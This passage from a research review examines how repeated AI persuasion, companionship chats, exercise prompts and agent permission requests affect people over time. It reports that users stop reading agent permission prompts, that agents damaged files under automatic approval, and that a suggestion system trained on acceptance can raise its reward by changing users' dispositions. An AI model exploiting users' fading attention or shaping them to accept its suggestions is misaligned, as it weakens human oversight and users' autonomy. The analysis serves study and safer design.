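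Among these people, the AI had initially raised agreement by 12.9 percentage points. At the follow-up, the effect was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the change had disappeared, but a small part of the AI's effect, produced in a quarter of an hour, probably lasted for most of a year. The researchers had not originally planned the follow-up, so its results deserve somewhat less confidence than the immediate ones.

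An effect on behaviour was harder to find later. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI that argued for donating raised the amount by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect. The charity still had the first donation, just as an app keeps a permission after the user's enthusiasm has passed.

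Velez and colleagues measured the same people several times in their social media pilot. The effect was 0.17 SD while the hidden instruction was active and 0.10 SD three weeks later. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks. After about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, no longer distinguishable from zero.

Across studies, effects on opinions seem to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. If an effect fell to 40% of its size every month, as the one-month follow-up might suggest, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 15%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different topics and AI models, but a single rate of decay does not fit both results.

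### Adding new doses to a fading effect

A simple calculation shows how fading limits repetition. Suppose every conversation has the same immediate effect, which counts as one dose, and a share *r* of the effect survives until the next conversation. Suppose also that the new effect adds to whatever is left, and that the remainder keeps shrinking by the same proportion in every gap. Immediately after the *n*th conversation, the total effect is:

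1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*)

As the conversations continue, the total effect approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) doses. If 15% of the effect survives until the next conversation (*r* = 0.15), the limit is 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18 doses. The second conversation brings the total to 1.15, so it provides most of the gain from repetition. If one dose is 12.9 percentage points, the total would not exceed about 15.2 points, however many times the person had the conversation.

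But the 15% figure comes from a gap of up to ten months, and people use assistants far more often than that. With shorter gaps, more of each effect remains, so the limit is higher.

| Gap between doses | Share surviving | Total after two doses | Total after five doses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About ten months | 15% | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| One month | 40% | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| Three weeks | 58% | 1.58 | 2.22 | 2.38 |
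| One week | 81% | 1.81 | 3.43 | 5.3 |

The one-month row uses a round figure within the range from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and the three-week row uses the social media pilot. Neither study had people repeat the conversation. The weekly figure is the rate that would leave 40% after a month if the loss were steady, and nobody measured it. Since changes in opinion seem to fade faster at first, the share left after the first week may be lower.

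The table probably overstates what weekly repetition could achieve. In the one-week row, five doses of 12.9 points each would move someone by 44 points on a 100-point scale, and many people start too close to the end of the scale to move that far. The AI would also have fewer new arguments to offer in a second conversation, and by the fifth the user may be bored or annoyed. If each dose is weaker than the last, the total effect levels off sooner and could fall.

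Other departures from the assumptions would make repetition more powerful. Reminders might slow the fading, as revision helps students remember what they have learned. If the 15% that survives ten months never faded further, each conversation would leave a permanent 0.15 of a dose, and the total would grow without limit. It would reach 2.35 doses after ten conversations instead of 1.18. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or compound it.

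Repetition may matter more for maintaining an opinion than for pushing it further. In the one-month row, the effect of a single conversation falls to 0.4 of a dose by the time the next is due. With regular conversations, the effect remaining just before each one would eventually level off at about 0.67 of a dose. This would help a campaign that needs support on a particular election day, because it can't know when each voter last discussed the issue. An app that needs only a single tap can ask for it right after trying to persuade the user, when the effect is strongest.

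## Trials lasting days to months: companionship, advice and exercise

People rarely discuss politics with AI in ordinary use, so a trial about politics mostly tests brief, occasional arguments. Researchers have also followed people who talked to an AI every day about their feelings and relationships, where the main thing repeated was the contact itself. Others have sent frequent exercise prompts to people who had usually signed up for them.

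### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but smokers can crave cigarettes long after they stop enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting would also separate in people who used a friendly chatbot. 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

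The researchers controlled the AI's friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote a reply. Adding the vector produced humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience, while subtracting it produced cold, formal replies. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When the researchers simulated users asking the model to change its manner mid-conversation, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for a strongly steered model.

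Participants were randomly assigned an AI with one of five levels of warmth, from very cold to very warm. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or British policy, and to use an AI that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the 19 sessions after the first, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points. So about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold versions rather than finding the warm ones less engaging.

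| Rating, out of 100 | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2, not significant | Difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
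| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Sadness at parting, the main measure of wanting, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. The final week drove this rise because the conversations were then ending for good. Participants may have been just as attached in week two, when they could expect another conversation on Monday, so the increase is weaker evidence of growing attachment than a steady rise would have been.

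Kirk and colleagues also gave people a chance to act on their attachment. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would be shut down and could either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. They earned a fixed wage, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. On average, the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. Surprisingly many people said goodbye to the coldest version, although 15.8% of them felt worse about it afterwards.

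The split between liking and wanting also appeared in some individuals. When the researchers fitted a trend to each person's ratings, liking for the AI and sadness at parting both rose in 45% of people, while in 23% liking fell and sadness grew. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this split. Both groups had a month of conversations, so the comparison shows the effect of warmth. It doesn't show how many people would have developed the split after fewer sessions.

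### One conversation compared with a month

To study the effect of repetition, Kirk and colleagues compared these people with 1,506 others who had only one session with the AI and answered another survey about five weeks later. The researchers randomly assigned people to a warm or cold version of the AI within each study, but did not randomly assign them to one study or the other.

After a month of conversations, people who used the warm versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who used the cold ones. Among people who had one session, the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. The warm versions also raised belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points after a month, compared with a non-significant 0.9 points after one session.

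Repetition could explain the difference between the two studies, but so could the timing of the surveys. People in the month-long study answered right after their last conversation, while those in the other study had gone weeks without one. A single conversation might have had a similar effect that faded before the survey. A fairer comparison would give one group its only conversation on the last day of the other group's month.

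The goodbye task avoids this problem because both groups did it at the end of a session. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, about 28% did so after one session. Some of the gap could still arise because people who sign up for a month of conversations and complete it are more likely to say goodbye anyway.

These outcomes concern how people felt about the AI, not whether they followed its suggestions. Each week the AI also discussed moral dilemmas with participants and talked to them about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues have left those results for a separate paper, which could show whether growing attachment makes people more willing to accept an AI's moral views or requests.

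### Attachment to commercial assistants

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) studied commercial chatbots rather than ones that researchers had steered towards friendship, which few people use. They asked 89 people to discuss personal and emotional matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would.

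Ratings of attachment to the AI rose by an average of 61% in the first group and 28% in the second, a difference of 33 percentage points (confidence interval 2 to 64). These percentages make the change look bigger than it was, because a move from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a 100% increase. Fewer than half of the people (36 of 89) said they felt attached at the end.

Dependence did not clearly increase. Chandra and colleagues measured it with questions about symptoms such as excessive use, withdrawal and loss of control. The change in the first group differed from that in the second by less than one percentage point, but the confidence interval ran from −11.7 to 10.3, so the study could have missed some increase in dependence from five weeks of emotional use.

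People who used AI for emotional matters also became more comfortable asking it for help with stress, health and difficult social situations, but not more comfortable seeking companionship from it. The gap between the groups did not widen significantly over the weeks on any measure, so the study can't show whether five weeks had a larger effect than two.

### Advice over five days

*Tailored to you* comes closer to testing repeated suggestions, because its 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days asking an AI for advice about their relationships. The researchers randomly assigned each person a plain chatbot, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile based on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

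People grew more receptive to the AI whichever version they used. Their sense of closeness to it rose by 0.15 points per session, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14. They also reported following its advice more, by 0.08 points per session, or about 0.3 points from the first day to the fifth. The topic changed daily and everyone had all five sessions, so some of the rise could reflect the order of topics or practice at using the chatbot.

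Personalisation made people less receptive at first. After one session, reported uptake was 0.34 points lower with the version designed to remember conversations and 0.39 points lower with the version that had a profile. The gap for the profile version shrank by about 0.05 points per session, which would leave about 0.2 points by the fifth day. The researchers suggest that people may have reacted against the AI because it seemed to know too much about them too soon.

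That explanation doesn't fit the version with memory well, because its memory was empty on the first day. But it already had the same instructions to personalise its replies as the version with a profile, and these may have made its advice less appealing in some other way, for example by making its personal tone sound forced.

Neither kind of personalisation affected closeness or regret about sharing information. In a final task, participants chose among the AI's ideas for new uses of a household object, some of them impossible. People who had used a personalised version for five days accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did.

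### Whether using AI made it seem more acceptable

Participants in the same study also reported, before and after the five days, what they thought was acceptable for people in general, which most trials of this length do not measure. Agreement that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots rose by 0.17 points, compared with 0.45 for seeking care, 0.47 for seeking friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information. The largest increase was therefore for something close to what participants had been doing all week, talking to an AI about their private lives.

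This is some of the most direct evidence that an activity can come to seem more acceptable as people repeat it. But every participant used an AI, so there was no control group to show how much their answers would have changed without it. People may also have guessed what the researchers expected, or answered differently because they had already thought about the question once. The participants had volunteered to talk to a chatbot, so none of them had refused the activity they came to see as more acceptable.

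Approving more of chatbot friendships may not make people want one themselves. Participants in the five-week study by Chandra and colleagues became no more comfortable seeking companionship from AI, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

Closeness rose over these five days, whereas in the trial by Kirk and colleagues people felt less and less understood over four weeks. The findings could both fit an early rise followed by a longer decline, because Kirk and colleagues first asked about feeling understood at the end of the first week and would have missed any rise before then. Differences between the chatbots or the questions could also explain the contrast.

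### From accepting advice to following it

*Tailored to you* cites a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported having followed its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. According to the trial paper's title, the advice did not improve people's wellbeing. People evidently don't need weeks of exposure to an AI before they act on its advice.

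People do seem to care about an AI's reasons. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues that the same paper cites, people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it justified the advice badly. If this holds over longer periods, a user's growing trust may increase an assistant's influence less when it repeats a weak argument than when it gives good reasons.

### Randomising every prompt

Studies of exercise prompts avoid one difficulty of the companionship studies, because researchers can count what people do. The prompts also differ from a request for a user's contacts, because most recipients want to exercise more. Someone who ignores a suggestion to go for a walk may be in a meeting or tired, but is unlikely to think walking is wrong.

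Researchers usually test such prompts with a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each prompt separately. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* describes the app's original six-week trial, with 44 adults.

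Up to five times a day, at times the user had chosen, the app randomized whether to send a suggestion. If it sent one, it also picked at random between a walk of two to five minutes and a minute or two of movement to break up sitting. A wristband recorded the user's steps over the next 30 minutes. The researchers could rule out suggestions in unsafe situations, such as when the user was driving.

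Because chance decides whether each prompt goes out, busy afternoons and sunny mornings are about equally common with and without one. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of a prompt on any given day of the trial:

effect on day *d* = average steps after a prompt on day *d* − average steps after no prompt on day *d*

This method provides a lot of data from a small group. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2024) used HeartSteps data from 37 adults over 42 days. At five occasions a day, that gives up to 7,770 decisions about whether to send a prompt. The occasions are not independent, since they come from the same 37 people, but each person can be compared with themselves.

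The method can also reveal a decline that an average would hide. Suppose a prompt adds 100 steps on the first day and the effect falls steadily to zero by day 42. The average effect over the trial would be 50 steps, which would suggest a moderately useful app even though the prompts had stopped working by the end.

A falling curve still would not prove that repetition caused the decline. By the sixth week the weather may have changed, and the wristband is no longer a novelty. To separate these influences from the effect of earlier prompts, researchers could start some people's prompts in week six, as in the design by Wang and Baiocchi. They could also randomly assign people to frequent or infrequent prompts for the whole trial.

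### Why prompts lose their effect

Prompts seem to become less effective with repetition. In a micro-randomised trial with university students, daily motivational texts may have led to more walking at first, but the effect shrank over time. This fits the wider evidence on messages people see too often.

Qian and colleagues say frequent prompts can fail in two ways. Prompts interrupt people and may annoy them until they stop using the app. People may also gradually get used to the notifications and stop noticing them. The researchers therefore recommend sending only as many prompts as are needed for the desired effect, and sending them when they are most likely to work.

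The user does not have to change their mind about exercise in either case. For example, a person can dismiss every reminder and still believe in daily walks as firmly as before.

HeartSteps II, a year-long trial with overweight but otherwise healthy adults in Southern California, could show what happens after the first few weeks. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses the trial's data to model how engagement and walking influence each other, but only for ten participants. The researchers chose people who were missing less than 40% of their key data and whose answers varied enough within each day. People who lose interest in an app tend to leave gaps in the data, so these ten are a poor guide to how quickly a typical user stops responding.

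### Feelings about exercise

The HeartSteps researchers have since changed what they want prompts to achieve. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of the app. The second used software designed to increase the number of steps people took in the half hour after each suggestion. The third pairs suggestions to walk with something pleasant. It is meant to improve how people feel about physical activity, because recent evidence links lasting change more closely to those feelings than to short bursts of walking.

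A six-week study suggests that feelings about physical activity can change without much effect on behaviour. *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)* compared 39 people's answers before and after a series of messages. Their attitude to activity improved by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.82). Their daily step count rose by only 80, which was not statistically significant.

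The reverse happened in many of the experiments on repeated requests, where people complied without changing their minds. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a useful increase in walking. The improvement in attitude is also uncertain because it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and people who have just received six weeks of cheerful messages about walking may feel they ought to report enjoying it more.

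### Videos of an ideal self

A more elaborate kind of prompt shows people a version of themselves that has already succeeded. He, Ding and colleagues (2026) call this AI self-modelling in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* They used AI to put participants' faces on videos of fitter people doing crunches and wall-sits (holding a sitting position against a wall). Participants watched a 30- to 40-second video before each exercise, then did the exercise until they were exhausted.

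In the first study, which lasted a week, nine people watched the videos, ten heard motivational messages in a copy of their own voice, and nine had neither. The voice messages had no reliable benefit, and many participants found them funny or distracting. To measure progress, He and colleagues calculated how far each person had improved on their own first day, as a percentage. They then fitted a curve to the gap between the video group and the control group. For wall-sits, the curve was:

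gap = 39.80 + 4.97*t* − 2.61*t*²

*t* is the number of days after day 4, so day 1 is −3 and day 7 is 3. The minus sign before *t*² means the video group's lead grows more slowly over time and may eventually shrink. The coefficients for both exercises give these gaps.

| Day | Wall-sit gap (percentage points) | Crunch gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 39.8 | 30.8 |
| 7 | 31.2 | 62.5 |

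The lead in wall-sits peaked at about 42 points around day 5, while the lead in crunches was still growing on day 7. These figures are very imprecise because each group had only nine people. On day 7, the standard error of the wall-sit lead was 42.6 points, larger than the lead itself, so the different trends in the two exercises may be due to chance.

The second study lasted four weeks and compared only two conditions, videos and no videos. It included 18 people from the first study and 13 new ones. In the first week, the video group was ahead by about 18 points in wall-sits and 15 in crunches. In the last week, it was ahead by 31 and 28 points, both statistically significant leads. Although He and colleagues could not establish that the leads had grown, the videos' benefit had clearly not disappeared.

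The video group improved faster than the control group at first, but this difference in speed faded around the second and third weeks, and the two groups then improved roughly in parallel. Its participants' interest also rose early, peaking between days 5 and 7, then declined towards the control group's level. Some complained that the videos had become repetitive.

He and colleagues think that people had by then adopted the figure in the video as a personal goal and no longer needed the video to motivate them. Participants' confidence in their ability to exercise generally kept rising, which fits this account. A simpler possibility is that the videos made people train harder in the first fortnight and they stayed fitter afterwards. Under either explanation, the later videos need not have had any effect.

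The researchers could have tested whether the later videos mattered by stopping them for half of the group after two weeks. If those people had kept their lead, the early videos would have been enough. If they had fallen back, the later videos must have been maintaining the benefit without visibly adding to it.

The evidence for a lasting benefit is also weak. He and colleagues assigned people to groups by physical condition rather than at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Only 15 of the 31 participants were still active at the end. Dropout was similar in both groups, but the control participants who stayed had initially been more interested in exercise than those who left. This probably made the videos look less effective than they were, though it is hard to be sure with so few people.

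### When prompts fade and reliance grows

In these trials, people often became less responsive to whatever was repeated while their ties to its source grew stronger. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows part of this pattern within the same people, whose enthusiasm for a warm chatbot faded while their sadness at parting from it increased. The contrast is less direct for exercise prompts, because researchers measured responses to prompts in some studies and reliance on an AI in others.

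One reason for the difference may be who starts the interaction. A notification arrives whether or not the user wants it and competes with whatever they are doing, while a person who asks an assistant for advice has already decided to pay attention to the answer. Health researchers call notifications "push" components and features that people open for themselves "pull" components. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes both in HeartSteps II, which sends notifications and has pages that users can consult at any time.

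Usefulness may matter too. People in the month-long trial found the warm chatbots less engaging over time, but the difference in how helpful they found the warm and cold versions stayed about the same. Users can still go to an assistant first with a problem after its novelty has worn off.

In the contacts example from the first section, the user might stop reading the weekly pop-up by the third week but already rely on the assistant for everyday decisions. If the user asks the assistant in the sixth week whether contact matching is worth turning on, and it says yes, the user may well agree, even though five identical pop-ups had failed. A company that tracked only the dismissed pop-ups would conclude that its assistant was losing influence over this user. To compare the effects of the pop-up and the assistant's advice, researchers could randomise each separately, early in some people's use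 of the system and late in others'.

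## Records of real use: approvals, acceptance rates and regretted actions

Most of the trials described so far lasted days or weeks, and many paid people to take part. Companies' logs, which software records automatically, cover people who use AI for their own purposes, sometimes for months. These logs show what people accepted, but rarely why. The companies also did not randomly assign who would see more suggestions, so heavy and light users may differ in many other ways.

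### Letting an agent act without asking

Some of the most detailed logs come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which can take actions such as editing files or running commands. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked permission for each action unless users changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

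Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks newcomers check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The interruptions suggest that some people are still watching, but one group could account for most of them while another approves everything and looks away. Comparing interruption rates within automatically approved sessions would help show whether the people who stopped checking each step are still paying attention.

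Selection probably explains part of the rise in automatic approval. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the comparison is partly between casual users and enthusiasts.

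The agent was also improving. Between August and December, its success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A user who gave the agent more freedom in month five may have been responding sensibly to a better tool. Tasks may also have become longer, which would make approving every step less practical.

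Different data would test each explanation for a rise in approvals.

| Possible reason for the rise | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| The suggestions improved | Approval rates when some users, chosen at random, keep the old version |
| Users learned when to trust the system | Whether they approve more good suggestions but still refuse bad ones |
| Sceptics left | Records that follow the same people and include those who quit |
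| Tasks changed | Approval of the same kind of request early and late |
| People stopped looking | Reading times, and responses to harmful requests planted as a test |
| The action came to seem more acceptable | Ratings of the action itself, collected away from the prompt |

### Acceptance rates for code suggestions

Programmers also see shorter suggestions, which complete the code they are typing. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at ZoomInfo, where developers accepted about a third of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Like many published rates, this is a snapshot, so it can't show whether the same developers accepted more in their sixth month than in their first.

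An acceptance rate can also rise because the tool has changed. In 2025, the makers of the code editor Cursor introduced a new suggestion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two changes gives the number of accepted suggestions relative to before:

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

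Programmers therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. The acceptance rate could have risen simply because the new model left out suggestions that they would have rejected.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate from a new model, but warns that focusing too much on this measure can favour many short, simple suggestions. For example, a tool that only suggested closing brackets might have a high acceptance rate but be of little use. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted code programmers keep, which helps to separate useful suggestions from those they accept and then delete.

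*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past were more likely to accept new ones. This might be because accepting one suggestion makes them more likely to accept the next, or because some developers are more willing than others from the start. To separate these explanations, a company could randomly give some new users easier suggestions in their first week, then compare how both groups respond to identical suggestions later.

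Studies based on logs can also leave out people who stopped using the tool. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares two years of activity on two groups of 400 devices. Users in one group had used the JetBrains AI Assistant every month from April to October 2024, and users in the other had never used it. Anyone who tried the assistant and stopped after a month is in neither group. This selection is reasonable for the study's aim of describing patterns rather than causes, but the results would be misleading as evidence of how people in general respond to months of suggestions.

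The average acceptance rate can rise when less willing users quit, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose half of new users accept 20% of suggestions and the other half accept 40%, for an average of 30%. If half of the less willing group quit, the average among those who remain rises to 33%. Collecting more sessions does not solve this problem unless they come from the same people. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, but they came from about 235,000 people, an average of only 1.7 sessions each.

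### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but a plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command.

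To measure attention, researchers need requests that people clearly should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, and one permission prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits habituation, but most testers missed the command even early on, so repetition within the session can't be the main reason they approved it. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, or taken less care because they were not working on their own projects. Testers who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often, in which case differences between testers would explain part of the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the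 study to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and almost half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

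It is hard to tell how much harm automatic approval causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them (28%). Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If the same were true of the agents in the damage reports, automatic approval would be about as common in the reports as in ordinary use. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how often people used automatic approval on similar tasks without any damage.

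### Habituation to security warnings

Studies of computer security warnings offer a better test of whether repetition itself reduces attention. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) had students download and review three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and had used a quiz to check that they remembered these instructions.

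The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day. Some were randomly assigned to see warnings whose colours, symbols or animation kept changing, while the rest always saw the same design. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%.

Random assignment helps rule out other explanations for the 21-point gap at the end. Both groups saw equally risky permissions and had the same chance to become less careful after installing a few risky apps with no bad results. The gap is therefore good evidence that people had stopped looking properly at a familiar design. Learning that the apps seemed harmless, or losing interest in the task, could still explain some of the 11-point fall in the group that saw the changing design.

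In the study's fitted model, each additional warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% when the warning's design stayed the same and 1.2% when it changed. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejection. This recovery fits habituation better than a permanent change in what people found acceptable.

Habituation can spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports, based on three experiments, that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Making warnings look or work differently from notifications reduced this effect. An agent that asks permission for dozens of harmless actions could similarly make its user less likely to notice an important request.

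### Approving an action without finding it acceptable

At the end of the app experiment, Vance and colleagues asked students how much each permission concerned them, on a scale from 1 to 7. The risky permissions averaged 6.03 and the safe ones 1.97. The students had been accepting more and more of the risky permissions, but their concern was still far too high for this to mean that they had come to find them acceptable. The researchers did not ask at the start, so concern could have fallen from an even higher level.

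Many of the programmers Salerno and colleagues surveyed had become less careful, but most still had firm limits. When asked directly, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give one full administrative control over their computer. Someone who approves prompts without reading them could easily grant access they would refuse if asked directly. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

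*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approvals with preferences people had stated minutes earlier. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time, and 12 of them let the assistant read private messages. The outcomes matched people's earlier preferences about 75% of the time.

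Inattention may not explain all of the mismatches, because people can reasonably change their minds when they see a request in context. Asking participants afterwards what they had approved, and whether they still wanted it, would help distinguish requests they had considered from those they had approved without reading.

### Conversations that people later regretted

Approval logs seldom show what people thought afterwards, but conversations sometimes do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

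One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three dimensions. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as close enough even if the human chose "mild" or "severe".

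| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each dimension. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one dimension.

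In these conversations, users usually asked for the AI's advice. Some spent 50 to 100 or more exchanges asking what to say to a romantic interest, and appeared to send the AI's wording with little or no change. They rarely objected to its advice. Distorted beliefs usually became more elaborate as a conversation went on, but the extent to which people handed over moral judgements or actions more often stayed stable. So repeated advice within a single conversation did not usually lead people to hand over increasingly important decisions.

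Sharma and colleagues found signs in about 1 in 5,600 conversations (0.018%) that users had acted against their values. Some had sent messages drafted by the AI to partners or relatives, then returned to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers could count only people who expressed regret in the same conversation. But regret does not prove that a message was out of character when the person sent it. Someone may disown a message only because it was badly received.

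The researchers also used a separate set of conversations in which people had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. People who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave a thumbs up more often than average, perhaps because they had not realised the beliefs were false. A good rating at the time is therefore weak evidence that someone would stand by the outcome later.

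Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have become more willing to seek and follow advice as they grew familiar with AI, but new versions of Claude also came out during this period, and the people who gave ratings may have changed. People may also have sent fewer complaints about basic mistakes as the AI made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated conversations. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics.

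Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether the same person relied on Claude more over time. Researchers could follow consenting users from their first conversation, including those who later leave, and ask them some weeks after each important decision whether they still agree with it. Comparing new and long-standing users of the same model in the same month would remove the effect of model changes, but the long-standing users would still be those who chose to stay.

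## Systems that learn which suggestions are accepted

Companies can also train a suggestion system on records of which suggestions people accept. An adaptive nudging system, which chooses each nudge based on the user's responses to earlier ones, could then change its users without anyone intending it.

The code editor Cursor already trains its suggestions this way. Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward, a number that tells the training process how good an outcome was. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

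0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor's system earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It is trained with reinforcement learning, in which it varies its suggestions somewhat at random and the rewarded ones become more likely. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

This method treats the chance of acceptance as something to predict. If suggestions can also change that chance, the system can increase its reward by raising the chance as well as by predicting it.

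### A model of repeated suggestion

The process can be written as a cycle that repeats in every round *t*:

1. The user starts with a disposition, *d*ₜ, which determines how likely they are to accept each possible suggestion.
2. The system makes a suggestion, *s*ₜ.
3. The user accepts or declines, and the system earns a reward, *r*ₜ, of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.
4. The suggestion may alter the user's disposition in the next round, so that *d*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*d*ₜ, *s*ₜ).

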